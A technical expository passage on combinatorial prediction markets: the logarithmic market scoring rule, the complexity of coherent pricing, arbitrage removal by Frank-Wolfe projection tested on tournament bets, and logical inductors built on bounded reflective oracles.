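In a market on whether φ is true, with b = 1 and no shares sold, the price of φ is 1/2. Buying ln 3 (about 1.1) shares of φ costs 0.69 and raises the price to 3/4. If φ is true, the buyer gains 0.41. In general, moving the price of the eventual outcome from p to p′ earns b·ln(p′/p). Since no price can exceed 1, all traders together can win at most b·ln 2 from this market, even if they see each price before they trade. With n outcomes and equal starting prices, the limit is b·ln n. For the whole tournament, the limit is about 44b, the same as the total for 63 separate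 markets, one on each game.

### Counting with prices

A single logarithmic market over all 2^63 outcomes would always have coherent prices, but its cost function would be a sum of 2^63 terms. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues prove in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that computing such prices is *#P-hard*. A fast method could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any problem in NP, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. The result holds even if traders can bet only on two-part clauses such as "φ or ψ".

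To see how prices can count, suppose a trader buys b·ln 5 shares of a clause. This multiplies the term of every outcome that makes the clause true by 5. With two prime sentences and two purchases, the terms change as follows:

| φ | ψ | At the start | After buying "φ or ψ" | After buying "not φ or ψ" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| true | false | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| false | true | 1 | 5 | 25 |
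| false | false | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | | 4 | 16 | 60 |

Each outcome that satisfies both clauses contributes 25 to the sum of 60, and the others contribute less than 25 altogether, so dividing 60 by 25 and rounding down gives the number of outcomes that satisfy both, which is 2. The sum can be calculated from the prices. The second purchase raises the price of "not φ or ψ" from 11/16 to 11/12, and 5 × 16 × (11/16)/(11/12) is 60. For N prime sentences, any multiplier above 2^N works in place of 5.

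Counting the outcomes that satisfy a list of clauses is #P-hard even if every clause has only two parts. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) shows that if traders can bet on any combination of K events, no method for the logarithmic rule is substantially faster than going through all 2^K outcomes. Pricing is faster for some restricted kinds of bets. For example, *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) characterises the bets that preserve a compact network of probabilities. Kroer and colleagues note that earlier fast methods for tournaments couldn't handle comparisons such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell".

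### Trading first and removing arbitrage afterwards

Kroer and colleagues avoid the enormous sum by giving each quantity, such as Duke's number of wins, its own small logarithmic market. Their program then removes contradictions between the markets:

1. It sells a trader the requested shares at the prices of the separate markets.
2. It fixes the prices of bets that finished games have decided.
3. It checks a list of linear conditions on the prices and trades against any that fail.
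4. It moves the prices to the nearest coherent list.

The program makes the trades in steps 3 and 4 on the market maker's own behalf, so the market maker keeps the riskless profit.

Step 3 comes from an earlier method that Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues used for a public market in 2012 (*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*). The method is fast but can miss contradictions. One natural condition is that the price of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. If φ, ψ and their negations are all priced at 1/2, conditions of this kind allow the earlier incoherent prices of 1 for all four clauses built from φ and ψ.

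Step 4 projects the prices onto the coherence polytope, but the distance it uses depends on the cost function. For the logarithmic rule, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Kroer and colleagues prove that the distance to the nearest coherent list equals the largest profit any trade can guarantee. A trader earns this profit by moving the prices to that list.

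### Two Frank-Wolfe steps by hand

The projection uses a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. It doesn't need a list of the polytope's corners or faces. Starting from any coherent list of prices, the program repeats these steps:

1. Work out the trade that would move the market to the candidate prices.
2. Find the outcome in which this trade does worst.
3. Move the candidate part of the way towards the truth values in that outcome.

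Suppose φ costs 0.8 and its negation costs 0.6, each in its own logarithmic market with b = 1. The search starts at 0.5 for both. If φ is true, moving the market there earns ln(0.5/0.8) in the first market and ln(0.5/0.4) in the second, where the price of "the negation is false" goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The total is −0.247. The later candidates give:

| Candidate prices of φ and its negation | Profit if φ is true | Profit if φ is false |
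|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.247 | 0.734 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.564 | −0.652 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.288 |

The first trade does worst if φ is true, so the program moves the candidate halfway towards prices of 1 and 0, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The new trade does worst if φ is false, so the program moves one-fifth of the way towards 0 and 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The trade at these prices makes a profit in both cases. The nearest coherent prices are about 0.62 and 0.38, where the profit is 0.184 whether φ is true or false.

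Kroer and colleagues use a version that keeps every outcome it has found and computes the best mixture of them after each step. Here it would reach the nearest prices as soon as it had found both outcomes. In a larger market, each candidate is still a weighted average of possible outcomes and is therefore coherent.

### Finding the worst outcome

In the tournament, finding the worst outcome for a trade means searching all the combinations of results that are still possible. Kroer and colleagues use Gurobi for this, a commercial solver for *integer programs* (optimisation problems with linear conditions on whole-number variables). Each bet has a variable that is 1 if the bet wins and 0 otherwise. For example, the four variables for Duke and Cornell getting "five wins" or "six wins" must add up to at most 1. Logical connectives are just as easy to express. For "φ and ψ", the earlier conditions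 on coherent prices also work for these variables.

Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but solvers can often rule out large groups of outcomes at once. Kroer and colleagues hoped this would usually be enough.

Before each projection, the program uses the solver to check whether each undecided bet can still win and whether it can still lose. It fixes the price at 1 if the bet must win and at 0 if it must lose. The average of the outcomes found during these checks is a good starting point for the projection because it gives every bet that is still undecided a price strictly between 0 and 1.

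Prices of exactly 0 or 1 cause trouble because the slope of the logarithm becomes infinite at 0. The program therefore searches a slightly shrunken copy of the polytope and shrinks it less as the search goes on. This technique comes from *Barrier Frank-Wolfe for Marginal Inference* (Krishnan, Lacoste-Julien and Sontag, 2015). Under the paper's bound, applied to the logarithmic rule, the error after k steps is at most proportional to 1/√k. Reducing the error tenfold could therefore take a hundred times as many calls to the solver.

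### When to stop

The program can tell how good a candidate is without knowing the nearest coherent prices. In the example, the trade to 0.6 and 0.4 earns at least 0.118. If φ had probability 0.6, this trade would have the highest average profit of any trade under the logarithmic rule, namely

0.6 × 0.118 + 0.4 × 0.288 = 0.186.

A trade can't guarantee more than it earns on average, so no trade can guarantee more than 0.186. The candidate therefore guarantees at least 63% of the largest possible riskless profit.

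The market's operator chooses the fraction at which the search stops. The search also stops if the upper limit on riskless profit is tiny, since the prices are then almost coherent. If time runs out, the program makes the best trade it has found if that trade can't lose money, and otherwise leaves the prices unchanged. Running out of time therefore never raises the market maker's largest possible loss, but it can leave the prices incoherent.

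### Replaying the bets

Predictalot took 93,036 bets. Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 of them, leaving out more complicated types, such as bets on two comparisons at once. They compared three market makers: separate markets only, separate markets with the linear conditions, and the full method with projections.

The records lacked some of the data needed for the replay. Kroer and colleagues estimated the opening prices from bets placed about a day before the first game. They turned each bet into an order to buy until the price reached a limit or the money ran out, drawing the limit at random between the average price the bettor had paid and 1. They tried five budgets and three sets of random limits. They entered each result 100 minutes after the game began. Even the shortest games last about 120 minutes, so all three market makers received the results before the games ended.

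They measured accuracy by averaging the logarithms of the prices of the outcomes that occurred, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less. Across all budgets and random limits, the full method improved on the linear conditions by a median of 3.3% for quantities such as a team's number of wins, and by 2.2% for the bets people had actually made.

Each projection had a time limit of 30 minutes, and for the first few days none finished. The first success came on 21 March, after 45 games. From then on, the median improvement was 38% for the quantities and 9% for the bets. Replaying the 22 days of trades took about five hours on a standard workstation.

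With 18 games left, there were at most 2^18 = 262,144 possible outcomes, few enough for a program to list. The experiment therefore shows that projections can make prices much more accurate, but not that they are feasible with 2^63 outcomes. Kroer and colleagues expect more computing time and better hardware to help with larger problems. The preliminary check for decided bets was fast even at full size, and it sometimes made the full method more accurate before any projection had finished.

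### A model with only pairs

An alternative, *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), starts from a probability distribution that is simple enough to store. It keeps one number for each event and one for each pair of events, which makes 2,016 numbers for 63 games, and adjusts them after every trade. All prices come from the same distribution, so they are coherent if the program computes them exactly.

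The model was tested on 732 basic bets and 5,918 combinations of up to ten, all from the exchange Kalshi and about six professional basketball games on 7 March 2026. The program used a separate model for each game and computed prices only approximately. When it priced only the combinations, it would have earned about $114,000 on 3,973 bets. The actual prices earned about $244,000 on 5,436 bets, but the model's profit was steadier relative to its size. These figures don't measure how accurate or coherent the prices were.

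Pairs of sentences can't capture every logical connection. Suppose φ, ψ and χ each cost 1/2 and seem unrelated, and then the deductive process proves that an even number of them are true. Any two are still unrelated, so a model that matches only single sentences and pairs gives "φ and ψ and χ" a price of 1/8. Its price should be 0, because the proof rules out all three being true.

### From games to sentences

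Much of the tournament method would work for sentences of logic. A proved sentence such as "φ implies ψ" becomes a linear condition, and the check for decided bets finds sentences that follow from the proved ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The solver treats a statement of the form "there is an x such that ..." as a single variable, and can't connect it to other sentences until the deductive process proves a connection.

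The tournament was also easier because its rules were known in advance and every finished game reduced the number of possible outcomes. A logical inductor has to price more and more sentences, some of which the deductive process never proves or refutes.

The bettors' orders were also much simpler than the trades in a logical inductor. Each order had a fixed limit and budget, so the program could carry out the orders one at a time and then project the prices. That projection is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. An inductor's trades depend on the prices, so the inductor also has to find a fixed point. Frank-Wolfe could help with that search only by computing the projection of each candidate list of prices.

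Raising prices as traders buy doesn't protect an inductor either, because the logical induction criterion depends on what a trader could win if its purchases didn't move the listed prices.

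## An inductor that consults a reflective oracle

An inductor with coherent prices has to find a fixed point and respect logic at the same time. *Bounded oracle induction*, a post on the research website Alignment Forum, describes an inductor that leaves both tasks to an *oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. Because the oracle supplies the fixed point, one can calculate exactly how much precision the rest of the algorithm needs.

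### Programs that ask about themselves

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines the kind of oracle that the inductor uses. A question to a *reflective oracle* consists of a program and a rational number p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

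The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2.

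The probability x can also be irrational. Suppose the program makes the same query twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The oracle's answers are independent, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², and the only consistent value of x is 1/√2.

The required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability passes p, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. But at p any mixture of the two answers is allowed, as with the set-valued trading strategies, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. They consider lists that give the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. Their map updates the answers using the programs' probabilities, and each program's probability by following the program for one step. For example, a program that begins with a fair coin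 toss gets the average of the probabilities for its two possible continuations. A list that belongs to its own set of updates describes a reflective oracle.

### One time limit for the whole chain

The inductor only asks about programs with a limited running time. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why each question can't come with its own time limit. A program could work for n steps and then ask the oracle about a copy of itself with a limit of 2^n, a number it can write down in only about n steps. By repeating this, it could find the output of any program that eventually stops.

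A *bounded reflective oracle* instead applies one limit to a program, to every program that program queries it about, and so on. If any of them exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any answer. An unlimited reflective oracle also meets this weaker requirement, so the 2015 proof is enough to show that bounded ones exist, even though a reader commented that the post's own existence proof wasn't rigorous. With the limit, only finitely many queries matter, and a computer can in principle work out all the answers.

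### A distribution defined in terms of itself

The oracle inductor numbers the prime sentences and represents a world as a string of bits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. On day t it considers the first l(t) prime sentences. The price of a sentence is the probability that the following procedure draws a string that makes the sentence true:

1. With probability 2^-(t+3), return l(t) fair coin tosses.
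2. Otherwise, draw a random program to act as the trader, and a random budget, which is b with probability 2^-b.
3. Run the program for at most f(t) steps. It should name a condition, such as "φ or ψ". If it runs out of time, names a contradiction or might exceed its budget, use a condition that is always true.
4. Draw a string from the inductor's own distribution for day t, given that the condition holds.

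Step 4 is circular, so the prices have to solve an equation. Suppose there is only one sentence, φ. Of the random programs, 30% name φ, 10% name "not φ", and the other 60% name a condition that is always true. On day 1, the coin tosses have weight 1/16, so the price p must satisfy

p = 1/16 · 1/2 + 15/16 · (0.3 + 0.6·p),

which gives p = 5/7. By day 10 the coin tosses hardly matter, and the price is about 0.7499, close to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1).

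In general, the programs' choices depend on the prices, because traders may ask the oracle about any price up to and including today's. Suppose every program asks whether the price of φ is above 1/2, and names "not φ" if the answer is 1 and φ otherwise. The price is then exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers at random. The programs can switch sharply at a threshold, which the 2016 algorithm doesn't allow, but the oracle's random answer determines their choice when the price equals the threshold.

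These prices are always consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", because they come from a single distribution over strings. But they aren't fully coherent with what has been proved, because the coin tosses in step 1 can produce worlds that contradict it. If φ is a proved prime sentence, its negation still has a price of at least 2^-(t+4) on day t, which is 1/16,384 on day 10.

### Reading a probability by bisection

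The oracle only answers yes-or-no questions about probabilities, so the inductor finds a price by bisection, with one question for each midpoint. If the probability is exactly at a midpoint, the answer is random, but either half is correct because the midpoint belongs to both. On day t, the inductor asks

l(t) + ⌈log₂ l(t)⌉ + 2t + 7

questions per probability, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

In step 4, it draws the string one bit at a time. To choose the next bit, it reads the probability that the condition holds and the bits so far are correct, and the probability that all of this is true and the next bit is 1. It then chooses 1 with probability equal to the second divided by the first.

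A ratio of two very small numbers is sensitive to errors. Suppose both probabilities were below 2^-60 and the inductor queried the oracle 47 times about each. Both searches would end in the lowest interval, from 0 to 2^-47, and return its midpoint. The computed ratio would be 1, so the next bit would be 1 whatever the true ratio was.

The coin tosses in step 1 prevent this by giving every string some minimum probability. With 16 prime sentences on day 10, each string has a probability of at least 2^-13 · 2^-16 = 2^-29. The formula then gives 47 questions, which one can divide up as follows:

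| Questions | Formula | What they allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | l(t) | the coin tosses are spread over 2^16 strings |
| 13 | t + 3 | the coin tosses have a total weight of only 2^-13 |
| 4 | ⌈log₂ l(t)⌉ | errors add up over 16 bits |
| 14 | t + 4 | the total error has to stay within the tolerance |

After 47 questions, the interval is 2^18 times narrower than the smallest possible probability of a string. The error in each bit's probability is then at most about one part in 2^17, and over 16 bits the errors add up to at most about one part in 2^13.

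### Satisfiability in one question

The inductor also has to avoid drawing bits that make the condition impossible to satisfy. This requires solving the satisfiability problem, which is why keeping prices coherent is NP-hard, but the oracle solves it with one query. For a formula with n prime sentences, the query is about a program that tosses n coins and outputs 1 if the resulting world makes the formula true. The program outputs 1 with probability at least 2^-n if the formula is satisfiable, and with probability 0 otherwise. The inductor therefore queries whether the probability is above 2^-(n+1), a threshold it never equals.

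No world satisfies all four of the earlier clauses built from φ and ψ, so the probability is 0 and the oracle answers 0 for the threshold 1/8. If one clause is removed, one world in four satisfies the other three, so the probability is 1/4 and the oracle answers 1. A similar question tests whether a trader might have exceeded its budget on any earlier day in any of the remaining worlds.

On day 10, each bit requires two satisfiability checks and two searches, which together take at most 96 questions. Drawing all 16 bits after the trader has named its condition therefore takes at most 1,536. The oracle deals with both difficulties of pricing, because it also solves the PPAD-hard problem of finding equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle to choose the better of two moves always play a Nash equilibrium.

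### From shares to bets

In this system, each trader has 1 to bet every day and spreads it over the possible worlds instead of buying shares. If x is the true world, a trader that put T(x) on it gets back T(x)/P(x), where P(x) is the probability the inductor gave x, so its profit is T(x)/P(x) − 1.

By naming a condition, a trader spreads its money in proportion to the inductor's probabilities for the worlds where that condition holds. If φ costs 0.4 and the trader names φ, it gets back 1/0.4 = 2.5 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. This is the same as spending 1 on 2.5 shares of φ. A trader that names conditions at random divides its money according to their probabilities, so it can match smaller trades and sales too:

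| Trade at a price of 0.4 | How the trader names conditions | Profit if φ is true | Profit if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy 2.5 shares | always φ | 1.5 | −1 |
| buy 1 share | φ with probability 0.4, otherwise one that is always true | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| sell 1 share | "not φ" with probability 0.6, otherwise one that is always true | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Some trades are too large to convert. Buying 3 shares of φ at 0.4 and selling 2 shares of ψ at 0.3 would require probabilities of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Their total, 2.6, is also the most the trade can lose when each sentence's truth value is chosen separately. A trade can be converted only if this largest possible loss is at most 1.

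The bets don't encourage traders to reveal their own probabilities, as the post acknowledges. If a trader believes that φ has probability 0.5 and the price is 0.4, it expects to gain 0.25 by betting all its money on φ, but only about 0.04 by splitting the money equally between φ and "not φ".

### Why efficient traders can't exploit it

The companion post *oracle induction proofs* shows that no trader of this kind running within the time limit f(t) can exploit the inductor. To cover every polynomial-time trader, f has to grow faster than every polynomial, as 2^t does.

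The proof merges all traders and budgets into one trader, using the same weights as the random draw in step 2. Apart from the coin tosses and rounding errors, the inductor's distribution is the merged trader's distribution. The amount the merged trader puts on any world therefore exceeds that world's price by at most a small fraction of the price, so the trader can gain very little. In the one-sentence example on day 1, it gains 0.02 if φ is true and loses 0.05 if φ is false. With 16 prime sentences on day 10, it can gain about 2^-13 from the coin tosses and about 2^-13 from the rounding, or about 2^-12 in total. In general, its profit on day t is less than 2^-t in every world, so its total profit stays below 1.

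If one trader could exploit the inductor, the merged trader could too. The exploiting trader would never be stopped if its budget were large enough, and it has a fixed positive weight in the merged trader. The budgets limit the combined losses of all the other traders to 9/4, so the merged trader's profit would also have no upper bound.

### Two conjectures

A logical inductor must also withstand traders whose trades are too large to convert. According to *bounded oracle induction*, almost all the traders in the 2016 proofs are convertible, so the properties established by those proofs also hold for oracle inductors. The exceptions are the traders used to prove two theorems. The first is, roughly, that prices are right on average if bets are settled soon enough, and the second is that a logical inductor remains one after adopting a new axiom. *Bounded oracle induction* conjectures that convertible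 traders can replace these, in which case oracle inductors would have all the properties proved in 2016.

Another post, *passing troll bridge*, gives some support for this. It argues that all the 2016 properties survive if each trader can trade no more shares than its lowest possible wealth plus a constant. But the argument is informal, and the limit is different because it rises as a trader gets richer.

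The second conjecture is that some efficient share trader would exploit an oracle inductor, and some efficient trader of the new kind would exploit a logical inductor. The first half follows from the coin tosses in step 1. A proved prime sentence always costs at most 1 − 2^-(t+4). A share trader can buy 2^(t+4) shares of it every day, since that number has only t + 5 binary digits, and so gain at least 1 a day in every consistent world. This oracle inductor is therefore not a logical inductor in the 2016 sense, even if it turns out to share all the properties proved for those inductors.

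The second half is plausible because a trader that names conditions at random can spread its money over far more combinations than a share trader could write down. Nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of either that half or the first conjecture.

### What the oracle would cost

The oracle inductor is quick only if one doesn't count the oracle's work. The companion post calculates that the longest program the inductor asks about takes a number of steps proportional to at most

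l³ + t³·l² + l·f + f·log f,

where l and f are the values for day t. With l = 16 and f = 2^10 on day 10, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 287,000 steps. The budget check accounts for 256,000 of them.

Fallenstein and colleagues show how to compute an oracle for a finite set of questions if the programs ask only questions in the set. For n questions and programs that each consult the oracle at most B times, they construct a game with n·(2B + 1) players, each with two moves. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives suitable probabilities for the oracle's answers. For the program that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, three players are enough.

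For the inductor, the game would be impossibly large. With f = 2^10, the random program on day 10 can be any string of 1,024 bits, and different programs can ask different questions. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* argues that the oracle could also solve problems that need limited memory but may take exponential time, by passing an unfinished computation from one question to the next. A reader found this proof unclear. The post says that the oracle is computable but doesn't estimate how long computing it would take.

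Without a time limit on the programs, a reflective oracle is even harder to compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some such oracle is *limit-computable*, which is the best available guarantee. A program can produce approximations that converge to the probabilities of the oracle's answers, but it needn't ever indicate how close they are.
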